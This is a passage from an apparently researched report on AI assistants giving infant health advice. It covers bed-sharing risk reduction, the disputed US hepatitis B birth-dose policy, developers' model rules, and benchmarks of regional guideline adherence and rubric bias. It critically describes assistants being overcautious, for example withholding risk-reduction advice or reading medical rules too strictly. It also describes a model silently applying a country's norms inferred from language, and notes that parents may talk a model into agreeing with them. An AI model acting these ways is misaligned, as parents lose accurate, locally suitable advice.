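The bodies also agree that a bed is less dangerous when the mattress is firm and flat, the baby lies on his back, and pillows and duvets are well away from him. The UK bodies add that other children and pets should stay out of the bed. The Lullaby Trust tells parents to check for gaps where the baby could get trapped, and never to leave him alone in an adult bed.

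An assistant shouldn't use the AAP's list to rank the dangers. The statement lists the risk as 5 to 10 times the "baseline risk" of bed-sharing for a full-term baby under four months, and 2 to 5 times for a premature baby. Taken literally, these figures would mean that sharing a bed with a premature newborn is safer than sharing with a full-term one, but the British bodies advise the opposite.

### What happens after "never"

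The case for a flat "no" is that it is simple and appears to have worked in the Netherlands, where the share of families sharing a bed with young babies fell from 13% in 1999 to under 5% in 2011 after a campaign against it. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that warning only about particular hazards has failed, since many of the deaths still involve those hazards. They suggest that groups promoting bed-sharing may explain why it rose from 14.5% to 21.8% among living babies between the two English studies.

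Results in the United States have been less encouraging. Bed-sharing among Black and Hispanic families rose between 1993 and 2010, although nearly half of night-time caregivers had discussed it with a doctor. In one trial, high-risk families who received extra messages against bed-sharing shared a bed as often as the comparison group.

The most serious objection is that parents who avoid the bed may fall asleep with the baby somewhere more dangerous. Several families whose babies died in the 2003–06 English study told the researchers that they had been advised not to share a bed, so they fed the baby on a sofa and fell asleep there. Blair and colleagues don't say how many, and parents can also fall asleep while feeding a baby on a sofa without having had such advice. The Lullaby Trust's survey found plenty of parents sleeping on sofas with their babies in Britain, where official advice doesn't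 forbid bed-sharing. But even the AAP accepts that falling asleep with a baby in an adult bed is less hazardous than on a sofa or armchair.

Blair and colleagues estimated that a baby's odds of death are 28.8 times as high on a sofa as in a cot in the parents' room. Suppose parents of young babies stop bed-sharing, and most use a cot but some doze off with the baby on a sofa. By a rough calculation, if bed-sharing carries the 5.1-fold risk estimated by Carpenter and colleagues, the change saves lives unless about 15% of those parents end up on the sofa. If bed-sharing carries a 1.6-fold risk, about 2% would cancel the benefit. The real thresholds are probably higher, because some of the sofa deaths also involved alcohol or smoking. Nobody has measured how many parents switch to a sofa, and the choice between advising parents never to bed-share and explaining how to lower the risk depends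 heavily on that number.

Risk reduction means telling parents how to lower the risk of something they may do anyway. An assistant can do this without calling the practice safe. The AAP does some of this in its own statement, which advises parents who might fall asleep while feeding in bed to clear away pillows and blankets first, and to move the baby back to the cot when they wake. An assistant that tells a tired parent only that the AAP says never to share a bed leaves out the advice that parent most needs.

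### The wahakura

In New Zealand, campaigns to reduce smoking had largely failed to protect Māori babies, according to *The provision of the baby box was associated with safe sleep practices*. Māori therefore worked with health professionals to develop the wahakura, a woven flax basket that draws on Māori tradition. It measures 36 by 72 cm and sits in the parents' bed. The baby stays within reach for feeding and comfort, while the sides help keep adults and bedding away from the baby's face. The wahakura can't undo the effects of smoking during pregnancy, but it is meant to protect smoke-exposed babies from suffocation in the months when they are most vulnerable. Families receive it together with individual advice on safe sleep.

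A randomised trial compared the wahakura with a bassinet, a small free-standing cot. Between June 2011 and April 2013, the researchers recruited pregnant women from two midwifery practices in Hawke's Bay, mostly in deprived areas, according to *Predictors of breastfeeding duration in a predominantly Māori population in New Zealand*. A local Māori researcher surveyed the mothers at one, three and six months. According to the trial's protocol, *Methodology and recruitment for a randomised controlled trial to evaluate the safety*, the team expected babies in the wahakura to do no worse on temperature, oxygen levels, head covering or total sleep. They also expected families with a wahakura to spend less of the night sharing the same surface, and to breastfeed more.

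At six months, the breastfeeding rate was 22.5% with the wahakura and 10.7% with the bassinet, or about one more breastfed baby for every eight or nine families given a wahakura. The difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04). The wahakura did not reduce unsafe sleep behaviour compared with the bassinet.

That second result compares the wahakura with a bassinet, which cautious health advice recommends. Matching the bassinet would be a success for a basket that lets the baby stay in the bed. The trial didn't compare the wahakura with bed-sharing without a basket, which many families would otherwise do. It also couldn't show an effect on deaths. If 2 in every 1,000 babies died, we would expect only two deaths in each group even in a trial with 1,000 babies per group.

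A plastic version, the Pēpi-Pod, is easier to mass-produce. *Beyond the rules*, a review of parents' views, describes a trial in 211 women whose babies were at higher risk, for example because the mother smoked. At two months, nearly half used the pod, but 61% were bed-sharing. At four months, when most babies had outgrown the pod, 81% were bed-sharing. The pod was never meant to end the custom, and it didn't, but it gave many families a safer option in the riskiest months.

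The Māori SIDS rate dropped sharply between 2009 and 2012, most of all in the areas the programme targeted. *The provision of the baby box* credits the wider effort with a 29% fall in infant mortality over time. The timing and location are consistent with the baskets saving lives, but families also received advice, and smoking or medical care may have changed in the same years. Areas chosen for their high death rates also tend to improve somewhat by chance. The national figures are a good reason to continue the programme, but they can't show how much of the fall is due to the basket.

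The success doesn't extend to every in-bed product. The AAP finds too little evidence to recommend for or against in-bed devices, and the Lullaby Trust advises against soft pods and nests. A parent who asks about "one of those baby nests" probably means a soft nest, not a wahakura.

### Asking without interrogating

A parent asked six questions about smoking, alcohol and drugs before getting any help may well stop replying or give the answers that seem expected. The Academy's protocol recommends open questions instead, such as "Does your baby ever end up in bed with you?" An assistant can ask where the baby sleeps and what that place is like. It also needs to know the baby's age and whether he was born early or small. The parent doesn't have to tell it whether she smokes or drinks, because it can list the conditions for her to check herself.

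Listing the conditions also works better because the risk changes. A family may have no hazards on Monday, but a parent may drink at a birthday party on Saturday, so a single "yes, you can share" would be out of date within days. But a parent can skim past a list more easily than a direct question, so the conditions belong near the top of the answer, in plain words.

If one of them applies and the family has no cot, the assistant should help them find one. In the US, local organisations provide free or cheap cots. The AAP accepts a firm, flat box or drawer with thin, firm padding as a short-term substitute in an emergency. In New Zealand, a midwife may be able to arrange a wahakura.

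Consider an American mother whose paediatrician told her never to share a bed. She writes that she now feeds her five-week-old son on the sofa at night so that she won't fall asleep with him in bed, but she keeps nodding off. The assistant could reply:

> It's important not to feed him on the sofa when you're this tired, because falling asleep with him there is much more dangerous than falling asleep with him in your bed. The safest place for him to sleep is on his back in his own cot or bassinet next to your bed, and your paediatrician's advice is standard in the US. But if you might doze off during a feed, feeding him in bed is less risky, as long as none of these is true tonight: you or anyone else in the bed smokes, has been drinking, or has taken something that causes drowsiness; you smoked while you were pregnant; or he was born before 37 weeks or weighed under 5½ pounds. You don't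 have to tell me which. If any of them is true, it would help to have another adult stay awake with you and put him back in his cot after the feed. If you're on your own, you could set a phone alarm before you start. Before you feed him in bed, the pillows and covers should be well away from him, he shouldn't be able to get stuck against the wall, and other children and pets should be kept out. A soft mattress isn't safe for this. He should go back in his own bed as soon as you wake. Where does he usually sleep after a feed, and do you have a cot or bassinet you can put beside you?

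## What AI developers' rules ask when official bodies disagree

Health bodies disagree about bed-sharing, but each has a settled position that an assistant can look up. American advice on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B is harder to report. It changed in December 2025 and changed back in March 2026 after a court ruling. In August the White House issued an order that contradicts the current schedule. An assistant can't simply defer to the government when parts of the government disagree, so its answer depends partly on the rules its developer has written.

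Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver, and a mother can pass it to her baby during birth. About 90% of babies infected this way develop a chronic infection, compared with about 5% of people infected as adults. A quarter of those with a chronic infection die early of liver disease. These figures come from *Universal Hepatitis B Vaccination at Birth*, a review by Ulrich, Fleming and colleagues (2025) for the Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota.

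WHO recommends that every baby get a first dose of hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth. Britain gives a dose at birth only to babies at known risk, such as those whose mothers carry the virus, and starts all others at eight weeks. Denmark vaccinates only children at known risk.

### How American advice changed and changed back

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, advises the CDC on vaccines. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccine for all babies, either before they left hospital or by two months of age. It dropped the two-month option in 2005.

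In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and appointed new ones. On 5 December the new committee voted 8 to 3 for "individual-based decision-making" when the mother has tested negative for hepatitis B, according to *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025), a press release from Kennedy's department. Parents and clinicians would decide together whether and when to vaccinate, and the committee advised families who declined the birth dose to wait until the baby was at least two months old. Babies whose mothers had tested positive, or whose mothers' status was unknown, would still get the vaccine within 12 hours of birth. The CDC adopted this advice on 16 December.

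The AAP and the American Academy of Family Physicians kept recommending the dose for every newborn, according to the Kansas Hospital Association's *CDC Adopts Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Immunization for Infants* (2025). At least 18 states did too, based on the list in *Outcomes and Implications of ACIP’s Vote on the Hepatitis B Vaccine* from ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

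The AAP and other medical groups also sued the government. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy concluded that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels. He suspended 13 appointments, all the new committee's votes, and the CDC's January decision to cut the list of routine childhood vaccines. The ruling is preliminary. Murphy found that the medical groups were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

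The government appealed only the block on the appointments, according to Raymond's (2026) report from the 6 October hearing, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The court appears not to have ruled by November. Even if the government wins, the hepatitis B vote stays suspended for now, although a revived committee could vote again. A group of states is pursuing a separate case in California.

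President Trump has meanwhile issued his own list in an executive order of 10 August, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). It places hepatitis B among the vaccines for high-risk groups or for families to decide on with a clinician. The order doesn't change the vaccine schedule, which the CDC sets after hearing from ACIP. The schedule is still the one from July 2025, according to Mosbergen's *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (2026).

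| Source | Advice when the mother has tested negative | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC schedule | Vaccinate at birth | In force again since March |
| Health department's fact sheet | Parents and clinician decide | Describes the suspended policy |
| White House order | High-risk groups, or parents and clinician decide | Does not change the schedule |
| AAP | Vaccinate at birth | Unchanged |
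| WHO | Vaccinate within 24 hours | Unchanged |
| UK | Start at eight weeks | Unchanged |

HHS's *Fact Sheet* on hepatitis B vaccination stayed online after the ruling without mentioning it. An assistant that quotes this page accurately could still misinform a parent about current federal advice.

### What the evidence shows

The health department calls the vaccine safe and effective for babies at risk, and neither side wants to withhold it from newborns whose mothers carry the virus or haven't been tested. The dispute is about babies whose mothers have tested negative.

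The main reason to vaccinate these babies at birth is that tests and records can fail. A woman may catch the virus after her test, the result may be wrong, or the laboratory may fail to report it correctly. A baby can also catch hepatitis B from someone at home. Asking the family doesn't rule this out, because about half of Americans with the virus don't know they have it. Ulrich and colleagues found that delaying the vaccine makes it no safer and gives no better long-term protection. *Hepatitis B Vaccination at Birth* (2026), a later review from the same university, reached the same conclusion.

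Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Ulrich and colleagues note that up to 18% of pregnant women are never tested, but under the December policy their babies still got the vaccine within 12 hours of birth. They also report a 99% fall in childhood infections since the early 1990s. The 99% comes from comparing an estimate of about 16,000 infections a year with fewer than 20 reported cases a year recently, although many infections are never reported. The estimate also covers children under ten infected after birth, whereas the recent cases are babies infected by their mothers. Infections have surely fallen a lot, but the birth dose can't explain the whole fall, since until 2005 federal advice allowed babies to start the vaccine at two months.

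CDC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2025), a summary of the December meeting, gives the evidence for the change. Only about 0.5% of pregnant women in the US carry the virus, and many countries with similarly low rates don't vaccinate every newborn. Reported infections began to fall before 1991, as blood screening improved and people adopted safer sex. In 2023, doctors reported only seven babies infected by their mothers, while a CDC model estimated about 601. Cynthia Nevison, a CDC contractor, told the committee that the model probably overestimates. The committee also heard ethical arguments for respecting parents' choices and giving no more vaccine than necessary.

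The figures of seven and 601 are both for babies of infected mothers, so neither can be used to answer the committee's question. There seems to be no good estimate of the risk when the mother has tested negative. It is probably very small, but the low case numbers come from a country that was vaccinating most of its newborns, so they don't show what would happen if it stopped. The health department also argued that testing finds "nearly all" infections in pregnancy, yet the model presented to its committee was based on the assumption that only about 88% of pregnant women are tested. Nevison questioned that estimate too.

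The comparison with other countries is fair but limited. Britain tests almost every pregnant woman, so fewer infected mothers go unnoticed there and a birth dose is less necessary as a safety net.

For a baby whose mother has tested negative, then, the birth dose adds a little protection with no known reduction in safety. A family could reasonably decide that the added protection is too small to matter to them. A health service has more reason to vaccinate everyone, because it can't tell which of its test results are wrong.

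Making a vaccine optional for one group may also lower uptake in another. *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a study of 1.3 million American babies. The share who got the hepatitis B vaccine at birth fell from 80% in 2020–2022 to 65.6% in the first half of 2026. The decline began in 2023, so the new policy can't explain all of it. But coverage also fell among babies whose mothers had chronic hepatitis B, from 97–98% to 93.9%, although official advice for them had never changed. Nearly 18,000 babies a year are born to infected mothers in the US. If coverage fell by the same amount among all of them, about 600 more would miss the dose each year.

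### Why no single authority is enough

Developers could give an assistant a simple rule, such as always following the parent's national authority. Under this rule, an assistant would have told American parents in January 2026 that the dose was optional after a negative test, and in late March that every newborn should have it, although the evidence had not changed. Roughly 900,000 American babies were born while the December policy was in force. The assistant would now have to decide whether to treat the CDC or the president as the national authority. The CDC's schedule has the stronger legal standing, but a parent who has watched the president sign an order may not know that.

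Requiring assistants to follow WHO would avoid this problem in the US but create one in Britain. WHO's advice has to work in places where many women give birth without being tested. An assistant that applied it in Leeds would tell a mother with a negative test that her son had missed an important dose, even though he was on schedule. She might worry for eight weeks, or lose trust in the midwife who told her nothing was due.

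If an assistant follows the majority of official bodies, its answer depends on which bodies it counts. American medical societies that have taken a position mostly favour giving the hepatitis B vaccine at birth, whereas many wealthy countries with little hepatitis B wait. The White House based its order on an assessment of which vaccines all "peer" countries consistently recommend. This test is stricter than a majority, since a vaccine could fail it if just one country didn't need the vaccine because it had better testing. If an assistant simply counted organisations, any group could influence the result by publishing a guideline.

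These rules also don't account for an individual baby's circumstances. If a newborn will live with a grandfather who carries hepatitis B, there is good reason to vaccinate the baby before it goes home, even in Britain.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude, in January 2026. The document describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and is used in training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it, so the constitution is evidence of what the company intends, and testing is needed to find out how Claude actually answers parents.

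*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, has no rule to follow a particular health body. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". In January 2026, Claude could therefore have told an American mother that the official advice had changed, but that the committee had not shown waiting to be safer. The same standard applies to the AAP and WHO. It would also stop Claude from attributing the 99% figure to the birth dose alone.

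The constitution rules out manipulation and misleading emphasis as well as lies, and both sides here have true figures that can mislead. If an assistant tells a mother with a negative test that 90% of infected newborns develop chronic disease, but leaves out how unlikely her baby is to be infected, it frightens her more than the facts warrant. Telling her that only seven cases were reported in 2023, without mentioning how many babies had been vaccinated, reassures her too much.

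Claude should also respect people's ability to reason for themselves, and avoid lecturing them or adding needless warnings. Askell and Carlsmith count poor medical answers given "out of excessive caution" as a failure. They want Claude to be welcome among people with different traditions and beliefs, and to avoid flattening those differences. Claude can explain what a practice means to those who follow it without endorsing every claim made for it, but it should take more care with alternative medicine because people may be harmed. It could thus tell a parent directly what an Ayurvedic remedy is supposed to do, but if she asked which herbs could replace the hepatitis B vaccine, it should tell her that none can.

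The constitution doesn't settle how far Claude should defer to a parent's choice. It protects a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", but its case for respecting risky choices mainly concerns risks that people take themselves. A baby is a third party whose interests Claude also has to weigh. Yet parents make most medical decisions for their children, so vaccination is arguably within their purview. A sensible reading is that Claude should leave the decision to the parents but be more insistent about a danger to the baby than about a similar danger to the parents themselves. Claude would then urge vaccination if the mother carries the virus, and more readily accept a family's decision to wait if she has tested negative.

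By default, Claude should not share its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. Childhood vaccines are now contested in American politics too, but whether a vaccine prevents infection is a factual question. Claude can answer it without giving an opinion on whether states should require vaccination for school.

Anthropic can also give Claude more specific guidelines, including on where to draw lines in medical advice. It may never publish some of them, so parents and health bodies can't know whether Claude has further instructions about vaccines.

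### OpenAI's Model Spec and other rules

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. Under it, models should help people make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should be objective by default and not steer people towards an agenda, but should also clarify assumptions and offer criticism where useful. They should be willing to discuss any topic from any perspective.

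An assistant can be objective without treating every position as equally well supported. It can report the White House's order and explain that the order didn't change the schedule. It can give the committee's reasons, including the comparison with other countries, and say that the committee had no good estimate of the risk to the babies in question. If it gave a parent only two matching lists of arguments, it would leave out the most useful information.

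The Model Spec also asks models to provide information "without giving regulated advice", which in medicine means not acting as the person's doctor. This is better read as letting the assistant tell a woman in a maternity ward what the current schedule recommends, what a negative test changes, and what to ask the midwife before the baby goes home. An overly strict reading could leave her with a list of official positions and a suggestion to ask a professional, when she has less than a day to decide.

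Developers and users can change some of these rules. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, the rule about regulated advice is set at "developer level", so a company that builds a health app on the model can alter it. The rule about objectivity is at "user level", so users as well as developers can change it. OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but this covers only its own products, so a baby-tracking app or a health ministry's chatbot running on the same model could answer differently.

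Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app have ruled out harmful medical inaccuracies, including information that conflicts with established medical consensus. This works well for questions about giving babies water or honey. It gives less guidance on the birth dose, because there is a consensus that the vaccine works but not on when every baby should start it. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models forbids users and developers from using them for unlicensed medical practice, but offers no way to choose between conflicting guidelines.

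WHO published guidance on large AI models in health in 2024. It warns that such models can give false, biased or incomplete answers and that people may trust them too much. It asks governments to have a regulator assess health applications and to require independent audits after release, with results reported for different groups. The guidance is mainly about oversight, so it doesn't cover what an assistant should do when WHO and a national authority disagree. But the audits could show whether an assistant gives parents in different countries advice that suits where they live.

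### The case for deference, and its limits

A public health official might object to giving assistants this much freedom. Health bodies employ specialists and have to answer for their decisions, whereas a model may misread a study and sound just as confident. It can also repeat a mistake far more widely than a doctor can. About 3.6 million babies are born in the US each year, so an assistant that persuaded one family in a hundred to skip the birth dose would leave about 36,000 more newborns a year without it. Determined parents may also be able to talk a model into agreeing with them. Askell and Carlsmith accept part of this argument. They favour fixed rules where mistakes are severe and individual judgement may not be reliable, and vaccine advice arguably meets both conditions.

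But a rule of deference can spread mistakes just as widely. An assistant that followed the CDC in January 2026 would have passed on the advice of a committee whose members the judge later called "distinctly unqualified". An assistant following the rule today must first decide which body to defer to, although the rule was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

The system corrected itself within three months without help from chatbots. Supporters of deference could cite this, and it is a reason for an assistant to be patient with institutions. But the correction happened because the AAP publicly disagreed with the government and sued. An assistant that hid the disagreement to sound loyal to the national authority would have kept parents from hearing the AAP's objection when it was most useful to them.

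The objection is convincing when health bodies agree. If WHO, national authorities and paediatricians all warn against giving water to newborns, an assistant should not override them because it has found a few contrary studies. When health bodies disagree, the assistant can explain who recommends what, whether the advice is in force, and whether the difference comes from evidence, local conditions or views about parents' choice. It need not make a recommendation of its own. It can also consider how each body reached its advice, for example whether it published a review and involved relevant experts. A parent can check that judgement more easily than a model's own reading of forty years of vaccine research.

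Suppose a pregnant woman in Ohio has tested negative for hepatitis B and has heard that the vaccine is now optional. An assistant should tell her that the federal schedule and the AAP both recommend it at birth. It should also explain that the policy she heard about was in force for three months before a court suspended it, and that the White House still favours leaving the choice to families. It can add that her negative test makes the risk to her baby very small, but that waiting has no known safety benefit. If a woman in Leeds with the same test result asks, it can tell her that her baby's first dose is due at eight weeks. It should tell both women that they need to let the midwife know before the birth if anyone at home has hepatitis B.

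## Which country's guidance assistants apply, and how their answers are graded

A developer's rules set out how an assistant should answer, but only testing can show which country's guidance it gives. The most direct test comes from Google, which published it with the medical publisher BMJ in November 2026. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on cases where American and international guidance differ.

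### One patient, two guidelines

BMJ Best Practice is a reference that doctors use to look up diagnosis and treatment. Some topics have separate US and international editions because recommendations differ between regions. Researchers used a Gemini model to compare the two editions of 82 topics and list the differences that would change a patient's care, such as a different first-choice drug or treatment threshold. Their software turned each difference into a patient case with two sets of marking criteria, one American and one international, which produced 731 pairs.

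One case is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years. The US edition recommends a statin for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk. The international edition follows NICE, which recommends routinely offering a statin only when the risk reaches 10%. An answer that starts her on a statin therefore passes in the US edition but fails in the international one.

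The researchers told seven Gemini models which region the patient was in and asked them for a plan. They repeated the test with a web search, with the guideline for the right region, and with the guideline for the wrong one. A Gemini model marked each plan on a four-point scale, and only the top mark counted as following the guidance.

| What the models had | US cases followed | International cases followed |
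|---|---|---|
| The case and the region only | 69% | 58% |
| A web search | 69% | 62% |
| The guideline for the right region | 82% | 77% |
| The guideline for the wrong region | below 69% | below 58% |

These are averages across the seven models, and the first two rows are calculated from differences the paper reports. Without sources, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US cases than on the international ones. A web search raised the international score by 4.2 points and left the US score almost unchanged. The matching guideline raised the international score by 18.9 points.

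American bias may not explain all of the 11-point gap. Giving the models the right guideline closed about half of it, which suggests that they had better knowledge of American practice. They still scored 5.4 points lower on international cases. They may still have followed some American practices, or the international criteria may be harder to satisfy.

Stating the region changed the models' vocabulary more reliably than their advice. On international cases, a model might refer to NHS pathways, a 999 call or Hartmann's solution (a British name for a fluid given by drip) while still applying criteria more typical of the US. This mistake is hard for a parent to spot because she would go by the local words. For example, an assistant could tell a mother in Leeds to ask her health visitor about her newborn's hepatitis B vaccine, but give her the American date for it.

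Every model scored lower with the wrong region's guideline than with no guideline at all. Bergamaschi and colleagues see some good in this, since it shows that models follow the text they are given. It also means that an assistant that retrieves the wrong document can do worse than one that retrieves nothing.

Out-of-date guidance had a similar effect. In a second set of 630 cases, based on recent changes to US recommendations, the models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time without sources. A web search raised that rate by 4.6 percentage points, and the updated guideline raised it by 15. The superseded guideline lowered every model's score to well below what it was without sources. This is a reason to worry about outdated pages like the US health department's fact sheet on hepatitis B.

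The length of the supplied guidance also matters. On a broader set of 3,200 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance 83.1% of the time with no guideline, 92.4% with the full guideline and 96.2% with only the relevant section. The full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and the model sometimes applied advice meant for another group. By the same logic, a baby-tracking app would do better to give its assistant the passage for the child's age and country than a whole national guideline.

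The study has serious limits. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the editions and marked every answer, including its own. Doctors agreed with its marks 89% of the time, but on 200 cases from outside the regional set. The doctors also saw an earlier version of the model's mark before they gave theirs, and the researchers then adjusted the marking instructions to fit the doctors' judgements on those same cases, so 89% is probably too high. The researchers didn't test Google's larger models or any other company's. Both editions come from one publisher and mostly reflect rich countries, so the study can't show how an assistant would handle the difference between Munich and rural Bihar. The cases also required a clinician's plan rather than an answer to a parent.

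### Recognising a guideline, following it and naming it

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft researchers and others, covers more countries but tests something simpler. The researchers generated a conversation between a patient and a clinician for each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. The guidelines came from nine countries and regions, WHO and a European specialist society. Children's medicine had the largest share of the recommendations, 19.4%.

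The researchers tested eight models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. In the first task, the models read conversations in which the clinician had applied a recommendation, and had to identify it. They identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations. In the second task, they had to name the guideline each recommendation came from, and succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time. In the third, the conversation stopped just before the clinician's advice, and the model had to write the next reply. Between 22% and 63% of these replies followed the recommendation. GPT-5 did best on the second and third tasks. It followed 61% of the recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within days.

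These figures probably understate how useful the answers were. Each conversation has one correct recommendation, so a model may have failed for first asking another sensible question or for giving another country's equally official advice. The models also had to recall titles from memory, whereas an assistant that searches the web can look them up. Even so, the low rate for titles is a reason for caution when an assistant says "according to the national guideline" without a link. The advice may be right and the source wrong, and a parent trying to settle an argument with her mother-in-law needs both to be correct.

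### When the language stands in for the country

Parents often don't say where they live, and a model may then guess from the language. The small experiment in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, June 2026) shows how much this can matter. Wong described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient was 38 and had blurred vision, morning nausea, spots before the eyes and a two-week headache that painkillers didn't relieve. The model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong ran each version 30 times, then added a sentence placing the patient in the United States and ran them all again.

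| Language of the message | Sent to the emergency room, no location given | Sent to the emergency room, US location given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the severity of the symptoms between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, so it seems to have understood them. Wong's explanation is that it inferred a country from the language and applied that country's habits, such as the Japanese habit of going to a clinic first. Two further checks support this. When Wong placed the English-speaking patient in Tokyo, emergency referrals fell from 30% to 7%, and in Mumbai they fell to zero. When the model translated the Japanese message into English and then assessed the translation, referrals rose from zero to 37%.

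But the explanation is incomplete. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, the six rates should have moved closer together once the message included the patient's US location. Instead they spread further apart, from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. Perhaps a US location stands out more in a Chinese message, or suggests a migrant without a regular doctor, but nobody has tested either idea. National habits also don't easily explain the Arabic result, because Arabic speakers live in many countries with very different health systems.

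The experiment covers one model and one adult patient. Running the same message thirty times shows how much the model's answer varies, but not how it would treat other symptoms. Wong did not compare the model's answers with clinicians' answers, so it is unclear whether the Japanese answers were too reassuring, the Chinese ones too alarming, or both. No native speakers or medical professionals independently checked that the six messages were equivalent, and the instructions to the model were always in English.

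MATRI, a chatbot that serves only India, showed much smaller differences between languages. It answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese, and checks each message for danger signs before replying (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *MATRI*). A newborn with a fever who is feeding poorly, for example, counts as an emergency. The team tested it with 150 messages in each language, based on the same patient profiles. It recognised 239 of the 270 cases that needed care that day or sooner, and raised 24 false alarms among the other 180. Among immediate emergencies, it missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese.

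MATRI doesn't have to guess the country, but it also relies on rules written by experts, so the comparison with Gemini can't show which of these advantages explains the difference in results. MATRI's ready-made emergency messages were at first only in English, so a woman who described an emergency in Hindi could get the right decision in a language she might not read.

### What this means for migrant parents

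Suppose a Hindi-speaking mother in Munich asks whether her five-month-old can start solids. If the assistant assumes that she lives in India, it will tell her to wait until six months. German advice would let her start now, but a few more weeks of milk usually won't harm a healthy baby. A wrong guess is much more serious if the baby has become drowsy after several bottles of water and the assistant suggests an appointment when he needs an ambulance. Wong's results show that a model can rate symptoms as equally serious and still give different advice about where to go for care. However, the patient was an adult with less clear-cut symptoms, so the results don't show that a model would make this mistake with the baby.

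The model gave reasons with every answer, but they never mentioned geography, so the parent would notice the difference only by asking the same question in two languages.

Adding a US location changed the English answers by only ten points, a difference that could be chance. Wong takes this as a sign that the model already assumed the patient was American. A mother in Lagos, Mumbai or Leeds who writes in English may therefore get American advice unless she says where she is.

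Wong suggests that developers give the assistant the patient's location, and that the assistant ask if it doesn't know. This is sensible but not enough, because Bergamaschi and colleagues told the models the region and the answers still leaned towards American practice. An assistant also needs the local guideline, and it should say which country's advice it is giving ("In Germany, the advice is...") so that the parent can correct a wrong guess.

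Researchers disagree about whether answers should vary between languages. Many medical benchmarks translate questions from one language and keep the original answers, so any difference between languages counts as an error. In the survey by Bui and colleagues, 57% of American medical professionals preferred adapted answers, compared with 35% in Germany. But the survey's two main options were an answer that is the same in every language and one that reflects the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. Neither is right for the mother in Munich, whose answer should be in Hindi and follow the advice for where her baby lives.

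### How HealthBench gives marks

How good an assistant's advice appears also depends on who wrote the marking criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is one of the best-known tests of health answers. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric written by doctors. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. A language model checks the answer against each criterion and gives all the points or none.

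One of HealthBench's themes, global health, is meant to test whether an answer suits the resources, diseases and forms of care where the user lives. When the benchmark came out, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% overall and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. Later models have scored higher. But the overall score combines thousands of criteria on many subjects, so a high score doesn't show that a model gives a mother in Mumbai advice suited to where she lives.

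A rubric can mark down advice that is correct where the family lives. Suppose a question about first foods carries 8 points for saying that solids start at six months, 5 for recommending a food with iron, 5 for ruling out honey and 2 for continuing to breastfeed. One assistant correctly tells a family in Munich that their 20-week-old can start now if she is ready, covers the other three points and gets 12 out of 20. Another covers the same three points but tells them to wait until six months, and gets full marks even though German advice doesn't require them to wait. The study of Instagram posts about first foods had the same flaw.

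### Myna Bolo's low marks

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) examined whether real rubrics do this, using an Indian chatbot called Myna Bolo. The chatbot belongs to the Myna Mahila Foundation, a local charity, and answers questions about sexual and reproductive health from women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The researchers found 637 questions on these subjects in HealthBench and gave Myna Bolo the 330 that consisted of a single message. It answered 244 and declined the other 86, mainly because they concerned places outside its knowledge, such as Egypt or Germany, or needed specialist expertise.

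HealthBench's automated grader gave the answers consistently low marks. Two reviewers then read them and concluded that many were accurate and suited to India, and that the criteria assumed a Western user. The paper describes seven examples, some of which support that conclusion better than others.

| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What earns the points | Evidence of Western bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
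| Laws on breastfeeding in public | No Indian law against it; a shawl gives privacy | Saying that the US protects it | Yes |
| Fish in pregnancy | Mostly local low-mercury fish, such as rohu and katla | Naming seven high-mercury fish to avoid | Partly |
| Cost of a contraceptive coil | Free in government hospitals; other prices in rupees | US insurance cover and prices in dollars | Yes |
| Cost of IVF | 100,000 to 250,000 rupees a cycle | Estimates for five parts of the world | Not Western, but little use in Mumbai |
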